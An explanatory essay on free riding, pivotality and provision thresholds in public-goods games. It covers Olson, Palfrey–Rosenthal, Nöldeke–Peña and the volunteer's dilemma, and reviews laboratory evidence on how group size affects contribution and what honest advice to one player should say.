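# Pivotality, provision thresholds and honest advice in many-player commons

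## Why accurate advice to one person among many can recommend doing nothing

A public good is a benefit that reaches everyone in a group whether or not they helped provide it, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. Street lighting, national defence and clean air are the usual examples. A commons is also open to everyone, but each person's use leaves less for others. Any boat may fish the open sea, for example, but the other boats cannot catch the fish it lands. People contribute to such goods by giving money or effort, and also by restraint, which means forgoing a private gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats limiting one's own pollution as a contribution in the same sense as volunteering for military service. Restraint therefore meets the same obstacle as any other contribution, because one person gives something up and everyone benefits.

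A free rider enjoys a good and leaves others to provide it. David Hume saw in his *Treatise* of 1739–40 that the temptation to free ride grows with the number of people involved. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. Hume thought a thousand people could not reach such an agreement, since each would look for a pretext to "lay the whole burden on others".

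Suppose one of Hume's thousand asks an adviser whether to turn up with a spade. The person or organisation an adviser serves is the principal. Honest advice is a truthful account of what the principal's own choice would change, plus a recommendation of what best serves the principal's actual aims. Quite often that recommendation will be to stay at home. Some simple arithmetic shows why, and also how easily the true part of such an answer can turn into a false claim.

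### A thousand players and a threefold return

Take 1,000 players who hold one unit of money each. Each decides, without seeing what the others do, whether to keep the unit or give it to a common fund. The fund turns every unit into three and pays the three out in equal parts to all 1,000 players, givers and keepers alike, so that one gift brings each of them 3/1,000 = 0.003. If g is what a player gives (0 or 1) and G is the sum of all gifts, that player ends with

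1 − g + 0.003 × G.

| Other players who give | Payoff from keeping | Payoff from giving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 2.500 | 1.503 |
| 999 | 3.997 | 3.000 |

Giving leaves the giver 0.997 worse off in every row. Keeping is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that leaves a player better off than any alternative, whatever the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone, and the only one in this game is for everybody to keep. Each player then ends with 1, although each would have had 3 if all had given. Economists call such a good linear because every gift adds the same amount, here three units, however many others give.

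An adviser who has worked through the table might tell the principal, "your contribution changes almost nothing". That is true of the giver's own return, which is 0.003 units, but false of the total. The one unit given becomes three, and the other 999 players receive 2.997 of them. After subtracting the giver's net loss of 0.997, the group is 2 units richer. The gain is easy to miss only because it is divided among so many players. The same distinction appears in an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, where a contribution "might add substantially to the overall provision" while the contributor's own share of the increase is "vanishingly small".

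The economist Vilfredo Pareto compared the individual's gain with the community's loss in a 1916 passage about restraint, which the encyclopedia's current edition reprints. If everyone but one person refrains from some harmful act, he wrote, the community's loss is very slight, and the one who acts gains far more than he loses as a member of the community. In the example, a lone keeper among 999 givers gains 0.997, and the others together lose 2.997. Their loss is slight compared with the roughly 3,000 units that the fund pays out, but it is about three times the keeper's gain.

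An honest adviser's recommendation now depends on what the principal wants. Let w be the value the principal puts on a unit in a stranger's hands, with a unit in the principal's own hands counting as 1. Giving a unit returns 0.003 to the principal and 2.997 to strangers, so it is worthwhile when 0.003 + 2.997w exceeds 1, or when w is above a figure just under one third. A principal who cares only about personal earnings should keep the unit, while one who counts strangers at half weight should give it in the same game. An adviser who told the second principal about the 0.003 but not the 2.997 would be misleading them, even though the number is correct.

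The recommendation also depends on how many people the adviser is speaking to. Once 334 players give, each giver receives 1.002 and is slightly better off than if nobody had given. An adviser to 334 players who could make a binding agreement could honestly tell all of them to give, even if all of them were selfish. If one of the 334 asked privately, the same adviser would have to say that keeping pays 1.999 if the other 333 give. The fund itself has no threshold at 334 gifts, since the 334th adds three units just as the 333rd did.

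### Olson's argument

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless the group is quite small or there is coercion or "some other special device". This contradicted many social theorists' assumption that people who share an interest will tend to act together to further it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom reports that Olson's argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

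Olson sorted groups by what one member's contribution does. In a privileged group, at least one member gains more from the good than its full cost and will provide it alone. In the example, if one of the 1,000 players drew 40 percent of everything the fund paid out, each unit she gave would bring her 1.2, so she would give regardless of what the others did. In an intermediate group, no member gains that much, but the others notice when someone withholds. Wikisum's anonymous study notes, *The logic of collective action*, give the criterion as a noticeable fall in the supply of the good or a noticeable rise in its cost. In a latent group, a member can withhold without any noticeable effect, and Olson expected nothing to happen unless someone added a private inducement. For example, a trade union can offer its members discounted insurance, which is a reason to join even for someone who is sure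 that one more member will not affect the wage.

Small groups have another advantage in Olson's account, because people who know one another can praise and shame. The linear game leaves this out, and group size alone has no effect in it. Keeping is dominant both for eight players who each get back 0.25 of a unit and for 1,000 who each get back 0.003. But the return to each member typically falls as a group grows. In *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty Olson saw in large groups to the barely perceptible return their members usually get.

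Olson went further and argued that even unselfish people would hold back in a latent group. He wrote that most people would consider a man who fights a flood with a pail a crank rather than a saint. The example is persuasive because a pail removes too little water to keep anyone downstream drier. Each recipient of a gift to the fund would find its effect just as hard to notice, but the effects add up to three units, so an altruist has good reason to give. A small private return is enough to argue against giving out of self-interest. Olson's argument extends to altruists only if the total effect is also negligible, which is not true of a linear good.

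### What people do in large groups

Economists have also tested Olson's thesis as a prediction about behaviour, using real money. *Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993), a survey of these experiments, describes a simple one. Four students receive $5 each and put as much as they like into an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among the four, so each dollar given returns 50 cents to the giver. A student who cares only about their own earnings should therefore give nothing. The four can generally be expected to put in between $8 and $12 of their combined $20.

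Four students are hardly enough to form a latent group, but *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) reports 87 experiments with 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. In each round, a student divided 50 tokens between a private account and a group account. A token in the group account paid every member 0.30 or 0.75 of what it would have paid its owner in the private account. The groups of 40 and 100 gave more than the groups of 4 and 10 when the return was 0.30, but size made no discernible difference when it was 0.75. In the later rounds, the groups of 100 were still contributing 30 to 40 percent of their tokens, even though more than a third of the members were not logging in and were counted as giving nothing. Most of the students played for course credit, but three groups of 40 that played for cash gave even more.

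The returns were generous, however. In a group of 100, a return of 0.30 to each member turns one token into 30, and givers come out ahead if just four people give. Isaac and colleagues also tried a return of 0.03 in groups of 40, where one token became only 1.2 and 34 of the 40 had to give for the givers to break even. Contributions in those groups fell substantially. In the one such group that played for cash, they dropped to about 5 percent in the fifth round and to zero in the tenth.

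In *Public good provision by large groups*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019) later tested Olson's argument under the conditions he had in mind, with many players and tiny returns. They linked four German laboratories so that up to 100 students could play at once. Each student had 120 euro cents to divide in each of ten rounds, and the percentages below are shares of that money.

| Players | Return to each member per unit given | Total produced per unit given | Given in round 1 | Given in round 10 | Average, ten rounds |
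|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 26.3% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 35.6% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% |

A forecast of zero contributions is wrong in every row. Weimann and colleagues conclude that large groups provide the good in the same way as small ones, which slightly overstates their results. Groups of 100 with a return of 0.04 did not differ significantly from groups of eight, but with only eight groups of each size, the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference. Groups of 100 with a return of 0.02 gave half as much as groups of eight, even though a gift produced the same total benefit in both. Olson was badly wrong about how these games begin, but by the tenth round every set of large groups was giving less than 8 percent, which is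 not far from what he predicted.

Weimann and colleagues think people give when they can easily see the advantage of giving together. They measure this advantage as the gap between the return to each member and 1/n, the return at which a gift breaks even for a group of n players as a whole. Groups of 20 with a return of 0.06 and groups of 100 with a return of 0.02 have the same gap, 0.01, and they gave nearly the same share, 12.0 and 13.4 percent. In the 1,000-player example the gap is 0.002, smaller than any they tested. One of their fitted curves, extrapolated that far beyond its data, would put average giving at about 10 percent.

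Experimenters have since run games as large as the one in the example. *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* covers online games with up to 1,000 simultaneous players, who behaved qualitatively like smaller groups. How much players gave depended heavily on what they learned about the others' choices. The general effect of group size on cooperation is still unsettled. As Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez note in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games* (2019), some scholars hold that larger groups cooperate less, some that they cooperate more, and others that cooperation is highest in groups of intermediate size.

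These results don't change the fact that a player who gave a unit always earned less in that round than they would have by keeping it. Confusion also explains little of the giving. Isaac and colleagues had ten people who had played earlier games play 60 more rounds at a return of 0.30, with a handout explaining which choices earned an individual the most. The players gave 51 percent at the start and were still giving 19 percent at the end.

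The other explanations call for different advice. Some players may enjoy giving or want to be fair, and honest advice has to count those aims. Others may give in the hope that the rest will follow, which is a belief about consequences that an adviser can check. In a group of 100 that belief is mostly mistaken, because players see only the group's average, and Weimann and colleagues judge it nearly impossible for one person to send the others a signal. Many people also give only if others do, and they cut back when they find that others are giving less, which is one reason contributions decline from round to round.

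In all these games, each unit contributed increases the good by the same amount, and no single contribution determines whether it exists. A bridge is different because nine-tenths of the money doesn't produce a bridge anyone can cross, so whoever supplies the last tenth makes a large difference. Does the advice to do nothing still hold when a few contributions can be decisive? The question matters for artificial intelligence because a handful of companies train the most capable models, and what one of them would achieve by holding back depends on whether its restraint is decisive or only lets its rivals go ahead without it. Meanwhile, a very large number of people and firms are each choosing how much work and judgement to hand over to AI systems. The argument about gradual disempowerment is that these choices, though individually too small to matter, could together cause humans to lose their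 influence over how society runs.

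## How a threshold makes a contribution decisive

A bridge has a threshold, a number or sum of contributions below which the group gets nothing. *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) sets out a model of such goods that economists still use. Each of n players decides, without seeing what the others do, whether to make a fixed contribution that costs c. If at least k players contribute, all n receive a benefit b, including those who gave nothing. If fewer than k contribute, nobody receives anything, and in the basic version the contributors don't get their money back.

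Suppose a fallen tree blocks a lane where four neighbours live. Moving it takes two people, and a third or fourth helper adds nothing. A clear lane is worth 1 to each neighbour and going out to help costs 0.2, so n = 4, k = 2, b = 1 and c = 0.2. Each neighbour decides overnight whether to be at the tree at seven the next morning.

| Other neighbours who go | Payoff from staying in | Payoff from going | Gain from going |
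|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Staying in is worse in one row, so it is not a dominant strategy, unlike keeping one's money in the linear fund. When exactly one other neighbour goes out, the next person is pivotal, because their choice decides whether the tree moves. In the other three rows, going out wastes effort because either one person can't move the tree or enough people are already there.

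### The chance of being pivotal

A neighbour deciding overnight doesn't know which row applies. Suppose each of the others will contribute with probability p, independently of the rest. A player is pivotal when exactly k − 1 of the n − 1 others contribute. For any particular set of k − 1 others, the chance that they all contribute while the remaining n − k stay out is p^(k−1) × (1 − p)^(n−k). There are (n−1 choose k−1) such sets, so the pivot probability is

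π = (n−1 choose k−1) × p^(k−1) × (1 − p)^(n−k).

A contributor receives b if at least k − 1 others contribute, and pays c whatever happens. A player who stays out receives b only if at least k others contribute. The two cases differ only when the number of other contributors is exactly k − 1, so the expected gain from contributing is

b × π − c.

A self-interested player therefore contributes only if b times the pivot probability π exceeds c. For the neighbours, π is 3p(1 − p)², and going out is in a player's interest if this is above 0.2.

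The pivot probability is zero when p is 0, because nobody else will come, and when p is 1, because all three others will. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) shows that it peaks in between, at p = (k−1)/(n−1), where the expected number of other contributors is exactly one short of the threshold. For the neighbours, the peak is at p = 1/3, where π is 4/9, or about 0.44. If the cost of going out were higher than that, no value of p would make it worthwhile.

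The ceiling is 0.44 because neighbours don't know who will turn up. A neighbour who knows that exactly one of the other three will come is certain to be pivotal, and would gain by going at any cost below 1. The expected number of other helpers is one both in this case and at the 0.44 ceiling.

### Three equilibria

An equilibrium is symmetric when all players use the same strategy, which here means the same p. One symmetric equilibrium is for nobody to go, because anyone who went alone would lose 0.2 without moving the tree. This holds whenever k is above 1, however valuable the good is. With such a threshold, free riding is no longer a dominant strategy, but everybody free riding remains an equilibrium.

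For p to lie strictly between 0 and 1, each player must be indifferent between going and staying in, since otherwise they would do whichever was better. That requires π = 0.2. As p increases, the pivot probability π rises to 0.44 and then falls, so it equals 0.2 twice, at p ≈ 0.08 and p ≈ 0.69. Nöldeke and Peña illustrate the model with the same numbers. The chances of success and the payoffs below follow from the binomial formula.

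| Probability that each neighbour goes | Chance that the tree moves | Average payoff | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | Yes |
| 0.08 | 3% | 0.02 | No |
| 0.69 | 91% | 0.77 | Yes |

The middle equilibrium is unstable. Suppose the neighbours come to believe that each will go with probability 0.10. The pivot probability is then 0.24, so going is worthwhile and more of them will go, which raises p until it reaches 0.69. Beyond 0.69, the tree is so likely to move anyway that going is no longer worthwhile, and p falls back. If the belief starts at 0.06, the pivot probability is only 0.16, going isn't worthwhile, and p drops to zero. A small difference in expectations around 0.08 therefore determines whether the lane is almost always clear or stays blocked.

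If all four neighbours go, any one of them could have stayed in and still found the lane clear, so everyone going is not an equilibrium. Exactly two going is an equilibrium, and it would give the neighbours 0.90 on average instead of 0.77, but to reach it they would have to know which two would go.

### Helping, being necessary and being pivotal

In the equilibrium at 0.69, three or four neighbours are at the tree on about 63 percent of mornings. They move it, but none of them is pivotal, since any one of them could have stayed in bed without changing the result. Each can fairly claim to have helped, although each neighbour's own choice to come lowered that neighbour's payoff by 0.2 and had no effect on the lane.

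Being pivotal also differs from being necessary in advance. A player is necessary in advance, or a veto player, if the others could not reach the threshold without that player. None of the four neighbours is necessary in advance, because any two can move the tree, but one of them may still turn out to be pivotal. If the tree needed all four, each would be necessary, but a neighbour who learned that another was ill would no longer be pivotal and could stay home with a clear conscience. In Hume's example of two neighbours draining a meadow, each is necessary, and each is also pivotal as long as the other does his part.

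A large share does not make a contribution pivotal either. Suppose a village needs 100,000 euros for a footbridge and receives gifts of 60,000, 35,000 and 5,000. All three donors are pivotal, and the smallest gift is as decisive as the largest. If a fourth donor then gives another 60,000, nobody is pivotal, because the village could return any one of the gifts and still build. A rich donor can close a wider gap than a poor one and so will be pivotal in more situations, but whether the donor is pivotal in a particular case depends on the other gifts.

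### Advice depends on a forecast

When a neighbour asks "does it matter whether I go?", the answer depends partly on what the other three will do. Two advisers can therefore agree on the costs, the benefits and the formula and still give opposite recommendations. One remembers that the last few fallen trees lay across the lane for days, and estimates a 5 percent chance that any given neighbour will go. The other has heard several neighbours say they need their cars in the morning, and estimates 30 percent. Both forecasts may be reasonable given what each adviser knows.

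| Forecast for each of the others | Tree moves if the principal stays in | Tree moves if the principal goes | Expected gain from going | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 14% | −0.06 | Stay in |
| 30% | 22% | 66% | +0.24 | Go |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | +0.18 | Go |
| 90% | 97% | almost 100% | −0.17 | Stay in |

If each of the others has a 5 percent chance of going, the recommendation is to stay in, because the effort will probably fail even with the principal's help. At 90 percent the recommendation is the same, because the effort will almost certainly succeed without that help. An adviser who says only "your contribution is unlikely to matter" doesn't tell the principal which case applies, and this is important if the principal might be able to persuade somebody else to come. It would be more useful to say that going is worthwhile if each of the others has between an 8 and a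 69 percent chance of going, and then to give the forecast and the evidence for it.

A single average can mislead when the neighbours' decisions are correlated. Suppose they all follow the same weather report, so that each will go with probability 0.90 if it is dry and 0.05 if it rains, and the chance of rain is 50 percent. The average is 47.5 percent, for which the formula gives a pivot probability of 0.39, high enough to favour going. But the principal is seldom pivotal whether or not it rains. The true pivot probability is the average of 0.135 and 0.027, about 0.08, so a self-interested principal should stay in.

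The principal's aims matter too, as with the linear fund. If the principal gives each neighbour's benefit half the weight of their own, a clear lane is worth 2.5 to them instead of 1. Going is then worthwhile at any pivot probability above 0.08, which widens the range of favourable forecasts to between about 3 and 82 percent. This principal should go even on the gloomier adviser's forecast of 5 percent, but should still stay in at 90 percent. A fifth contribution to a project that needed four helps no one, whereas a gift to the linear fund helped strangers whatever the others did.

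Giving advice is more complicated if all four neighbours consult the same adviser. Suppose the adviser expects each of them to go with probability 0.05 and so tells each to stay in. Nobody goes, and each neighbour can confirm that going alone would have been useless. The advice was correct for each of them, but the lane stays uncleared even though any two could have cleared it. If the adviser instead expects a probability of 0.30 and tells each to go, all four turn up, and any one of them could have stayed at home. A recommendation given to everyone is sound only if following it is an equilibrium. For instance, the adviser could have each neighbour draw lots and go with probability 0.69.

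### How often groups reach a threshold

In laboratory experiments, players usually choose how much to give, and the group's total has to reach a sum that everyone knows. Any division of that sum is an equilibrium if nobody gives more than the good is worth to them, so self-interest alone doesn't prevent success. *Full agreement and the provision of threshold public goods* (Alberti and Cartwright, 2016) nevertheless reports that groups reach the threshold only about 40 to 60 percent of the time, even with experience, and even though players in the standard game get their contributions back if the group falls short. When experimenters recommended an equal split, the obvious solution, the success rate still did not rise above 60 percent.

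Success rates vary widely around these typical figures, from 10 to 82 percent in a review by Croson and Marks cited in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran, 2009). Rates were higher with refunds and communication, and also depended on the step return, which is the good's total value to the group divided by the contributions needed to get it. *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods* (Croson and Marks, 1999) compared games with low, medium and high step returns and found that people gave more when the return was higher.

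The pivot rule suggests why. If a clear lane were worth 2 to each neighbour instead of 1, a pivot probability of 0.1 would be enough to justify going. The upper equilibrium would rise from 0.69 to about 0.80, and the chance of clearing the lane from 91 to 97 percent. The neighbours' step return is already 10, since two people spending 0.2 each produce a total benefit of 4. Rauchdobler and colleagues used a step return of only 1.5 in their experiment, so the neighbours' 91 percent does not indicate how often such groups would succeed.

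Groups also seem to do better when each member is hard to replace. In *Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?*, Alberti and Cartwright (2010) had groups of five play 25 rounds with different amounts of money to spend. Groups succeeded relatively often when members had so little that nearly everyone had to give most of it, and when they had so much that the threshold was easy to reach. They did worst in between, where the good required substantial gifts but no one person was critical. With only four or five groups in each condition, this evidence is suggestive at best. In a later experiment, Alberti and Cartwright provided the good only if every member proposed the same full list of contributions. Making everyone's agreement necessary raised the success rate once players had some experience, even though they had more to agree on.

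In an experiment by Rauchdobler and colleagues, players in groups of three had 20 points each, and every point in the group account paid each member half a point. In some conditions the account paid out only if it held at least 21, 39 or 57 points. Players made one decision for each threshold, forecast what the others would give, and learned nothing about the results until the end. Adding a threshold made groups worse off unless players got a full refund after a failure, in which case it made no difference. This is surprising because a threshold turns a game in which giving never pays into one in which it sometimes does. Higher thresholds led players to expect more of one another and to give somewhat more themselves, but they expected too much, and the groups often fell short.

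Donors outside the laboratory showed a similar pattern. Rauchdobler and colleagues describe a fundraising drive for the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, with a target of either $2,500 or $5,000. Donors gave $945 towards the lower target and $1,375 towards the higher one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

People can also fail because they are unable to do what they intended. *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (Chessa, Chessa and colleagues, 2026) studied 94 pairs of people. Each person had five minutes to clear 56 pieces of rubbish from a separate virtual room. They earned 20 cents for each piece they threw into the general bin and 10 cents for each piece they recycled correctly. If the pair correctly recycled at least 84 of their 112 pieces, each partner received another 10 euros. Neither could reach 84 alone, so both were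 certain to be needed from the start. Only 48 pairs (51 percent) succeeded, even though participants recycled 41 pieces on average, one short of an equal share. Those who found the virtual objects easier to handle did better, which suggests that many failures came from fumbling or running out of time rather than from free riding.

Half of the pairs had first met as avatars in a virtual world and done a short sorting task together. Of these 47 pairs, 28 reached the threshold, compared with 20 of the 47 pairs that had not met, but the difference was not significant in regressions that controlled for other factors. Pairs that had met also earned about 4 euros more per pair, which Chessa and colleagues attribute to better coordination that avoided needless recycling. However, the bonuses from the eight additional successes account for about 3.40 euros of that difference, so avoiding needless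 recycling can explain little of it.

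## The volunteer's dilemma and the effect of group size

Suppose the wind brings down a branch that one neighbour can drag aside alone. A clear lane is still worth b = 1 to each neighbour and going out still costs c = 0.2, but the threshold k is now 1. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann named this game the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. A player who volunteers gets b − c whatever the others do, while a player who stays in gets b if somebody else volunteers and nothing otherwise.

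With a threshold of one, everybody staying in is no longer an equilibrium, because a neighbour who expected nobody else to go would gain 0.8 by going. There are n equilibria in which exactly one player volunteers, but each player would prefer the volunteer to be someone else. If they have no way of settling who goes, that leaves the symmetric equilibrium, in which each volunteers with the same probability p.

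As with the fallen tree, going and staying in must then pay the same. Staying in pays b unless all n − 1 others stay in too, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(n−1). Therefore

b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)],

which simplifies to (1 − p)^(n−1) = c/b. Each player then volunteers with probability

p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1)),

and the probability that nobody does, (1 − p)^n, is

(c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

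For the branch, c/b is 0.2.

| Players | Chance that each volunteers | Chance that none of the others does | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.20 | 0.197 |

The third column gives the pivot probability, since volunteering changes the outcome exactly when no one else volunteers. Because players are indifferent between volunteering and not volunteering, this probability is c/b in a group of any size. The expected gain from volunteering is therefore zero in both a pair and a group of 100. In both, someone else volunteers 80 percent of the time, so an adviser can truthfully tell a player, "Someone else will probably do it."

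Yet the branch stays in the lane more often as the group grows. It stays there only if everyone stays in. At every group size, the probability that all the players but one stay in is 0.2, so the chance of failure is 0.2 times the probability that the last player stays in too. In a pair, that player goes out four times in five, so the chance of failure is 0.04. In a group of 100, the player goes out about once in 62 times, so the chance of failure is almost 0.2. Each player's expected payoff is 0.8 at every size. If the neighbours could agree on one volunteer, the average payoff would be 0.9 in a pair and 0.998 in a group of 100, so the larger group loses more per player when they can't agree.

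*Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie and Franzen, 1998) analyses a version of the game in which the volunteers split the cost equally. Each player is then more likely to volunteer, but that probability still falls as the group grows, and larger groups still provide too little.

### When the good needs more than one contributor

Nöldeke and Peña proved the corresponding results for thresholds above one. They compare groups of different sizes in the symmetric equilibrium with the highest payoff, which for the four neighbours and the fallen tree was the equilibrium at 0.69. As n grows with k fixed, each player's probability of contributing falls, and so do the payoff and the chance of success. Having more potential contributors would by itself raise the chance of success, but the fall in each player's probability of contributing always outweighs this.

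When costs are high enough, groups above a critical size never succeed. In Nöldeke and Peña's example, with a threshold of six, a cost of 0.2 and a benefit of 1, the critical size is 22. The other figures below follow from their equations.

| Players | Chance that each contributes | Chance of success | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.96 | 97% | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 80% | 0.66 |
| 15 | 0.41 | 63% | 0.55 |
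| 22 | 0.25 | 47% | 0.42 |
| 23 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Adding a 23rd player takes the group from succeeding nearly half the time to never succeeding. The highest attainable pivot probability falls from 0.201 to 0.199, which is below the cost of 0.2, so the only symmetric equilibrium left is for everyone to stay out. The probability falls because the number of other contributors varies more in a larger group, which makes it less likely to be exactly five, even when five is the expected number.

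However, the ceiling levels off above zero as the group grows, at about 0.175 for a threshold of six and about 0.37 for a threshold of two. A group of any size can therefore sustain contributions whose cost is below the limit for its threshold. The neighbours' street could grow without limit and still have an equilibrium in which the tree often gets moved, though the chance of success would fall from 91 percent to about 72 percent. When the cost of contributing is very low, large groups do worse in two ways as they grow, because more people turn up on average and the group still fails more often.

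A threshold that grows with the group has a harsher effect. Suppose a good needs contributions from more than half the members. With eight of 15 required, the pivot probability can reach 0.21, but with nine of 17 it cannot exceed 0.196, so at a cost of 0.2 the larger group has no symmetric equilibrium with any contributions. With 501 of 1,001 required, the maximum is 0.025, and it continues to fall towards zero roughly in proportion to one over the square root of n. Palfrey and Rosenthal argued in 1984 that as such groups grow, the only equilibria that can survive, whatever the cost, are those in which each player definitely contributes or definitely doesn't.

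All these results assume that all players have the same cost and benefit and know this. Nöldeke and Peña point out that the results can change when players know only their own costs and benefits. In one version of the volunteer's dilemma with this kind of private information, increasing the group size may make success more or less likely, but it always raises members' payoffs. A plausible reason is that a larger group is more likely to include someone with a low cost of volunteering.

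### What volunteers do in the laboratory

*Group Size and One-Shot Collective Action* (Franzen, 1995) reports an experiment with 203 people in groups of two to 101. The good was worth 100 to each member and volunteering cost 50, so the equilibrium chance of failure rises from 25 percent in a pair towards 50 percent as the group grows. The observed failure figures below are calculated from the volunteering rates, and the equilibrium figures come from the formulas above.

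| Players | Volunteered | Equilibrium | Nobody volunteers | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 50% | 12% | 25% |
| 3 | 58% | 29% | 7% | 35% |
| 5 | 43% | 16% | 6% | 42% |
| 7 | 25% | 11% | 13% | 45% |
| 9 | 35% | 8% | 2% | 46% |
| 21 | 30% | 3% | 0% | 48% |
| 51 | 20% | 1% | 0% | 49% |
| 101 | 35% | 1% | 0% | 50% |

People in larger groups were generally less willing to volunteer, as the model predicts, but not nearly reluctant enough for the groups to fail. With about 25 people per group size, differences from one row to the next mean little. Sources also disagree about whether the payments were real. *Let George Do It*, a later study of people's motives for helping, classifies them as hypothetical, while Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, writes that participants filled in a questionnaire and received their money after being sorted into groups.

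Later experiments with paid participants found much the same. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, had groups of two, three, six, nine and 12 play 20 rounds. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, yet outcomes with no volunteer became rarer, although in equilibrium they should become more common.

Kopányi-Peuker let each person decide only once, so nobody could learn from earlier rounds. The good was worth 10 euros to each member, and volunteering cost either 5 or 8 euros. At the lower cost, 31 percent volunteered in groups of three, very close to the equilibrium rate. In groups of 15, 39 and 103, the rates were 20, 23 and 21 percent, compared with equilibrium rates of about 5, 2 and 1 percent. At the higher cost, 20 percent volunteered in groups of three, and between 11 and 23 percent in the larger groups.

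At least one person volunteered in 67 percent of the groups of three at the lower cost, in 41 percent at the higher cost, and in all 16 of the larger groups. Only four of the larger groups had more than 15 members, but in equilibrium about half of the larger groups at the lower cost and four-fifths of those at the higher cost would have had no volunteer. The larger groups also wasted money. In the group of 103, about 22 people each paid 5 euros for something that one of them could have supplied.

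People in small groups don't reliably volunteer more often than in equilibrium. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, cites an experiment by Healy and Pate. When players had equal costs, volunteering cost a quarter of the benefit. In pairs, 51 percent of players volunteered, compared with 75 percent in equilibrium. In groups of six, 26 percent volunteered, compared with 24 percent in equilibrium. These rates imply that nobody would volunteer in about 24 percent of pairs and 17 percent of groups of six, so here too the larger groups failed less often.

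The problem remained when players had time to wait for one another to volunteer. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which any one of three players could make an investment that benefited all of them, and the round ended as soon as someone did. About 84 percent of groups made the investment within the two minutes allowed, roughly two-thirds of them only in the last moments.

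There is much less evidence on group size for thresholds above one. Croson and Marks's 2000 review of threshold experiments covered no group larger than ten. In 1993, Murnighan and colleagues asked students about hypothetical choices in larger groups. More students volunteered when the task needed more people, but the effect of group size varied across scenarios. Nobody seems to have tested whether real groups collapse at a critical size as Nöldeke and Peña's equilibrium does.

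### Bystanders in emergencies

Psychologists studied a similar problem well before Diekmann named the volunteer's dilemma. After Kitty Genovese was murdered in New York in 1964, newspapers claimed that almost 40 neighbours had watched without calling the police. A later investigation found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses, but the story prompted research on the bystander effect, the tendency of individuals to help less when more people are present.

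John Darley and Bibb Latané staged an epileptic seizure in 1968 and recorded whether participants reported it. Participants believed they were in a group of two, three or six, counting themselves and the victim. The more people they thought were present, the less likely they were to report the seizure. Latané and Darley found the same pattern in another experiment that year, in which participants could be in danger themselves if nobody acted.

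The seizure experiment is good evidence about individuals, but it did not measure how often groups help. Kopányi-Peuker notes that each group contained only one real participant and the rest were the experimenters' assistants, so the chance that at least one person would help has to be extrapolated. Guha reports that Diekmann's 1985 calculation gave a 99 percent chance of help with five potential helpers. If they decide independently, that corresponds to a 60 percent chance that each one helps. A bystander could therefore be less likely to help in a group than alone, even though the victim was almost certain to receive help.

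A success rate of 99 percent doesn't by itself refute the equilibrium, because the formula gives the same rate for five players if the burden of helping is about 2.5 percent of what the result is worth to each bystander. The experiment doesn't let us measure that ratio, since the main benefit went to the victim and the bystanders' stake was their concern for a stranger. Testing the model requires comparing success rates across group sizes while keeping individual payoffs the same, which is easier to do with monetary payoffs than in emergencies.

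Guha describes two studies that distinguish more clearly between what each person does and what the recipient gets. In an experiment by Frommell and colleagues, several people could each give money to one recipient. Each was less likely to give when there were more potential givers, but the recipient still received more money. Campos-Mercade modelled bystanders who choose when to step in. In his model, people in larger groups help less often and later, but the victim is more likely to receive help.

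### Why large groups do better than the equilibrium

Goeree and colleagues attribute the success of large groups to noise. In their model, players choose the better-paying option more often, but not always, because moods and mistakes also affect their choices. A large group needs very little noise to succeed. If each of 100 people has only a 3 percent chance of volunteering because of noise, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one will.

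People also differ consistently, so noise is only part of the explanation. In the larger groups, some players always volunteered and others never did. Guha attributes this to some people planning for the worst case. They assume nobody else will act, so they always volunteer, since b − c is better than nothing. If a tenth of every group were like this, groups of ten or more would always succeed, which fits Franzen's results. But ten people drawn at random from such a population would include no such person 35 percent of the time, so a random group would have to be larger to succeed reliably.

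Concern for others could have a similar effect. Suppose each player gives every other player's benefit half the weight of their own, with c/b still at 0.2. Success is then worth 1.5b to a player in a pair and 50.5b to one in a group of 100. In the symmetric equilibrium, the chance that nobody volunteers peaks at about 3.4 percent with four players and falls to about 0.4 percent with 100. With 100 purely self-interested players, it would be almost 20 percent.

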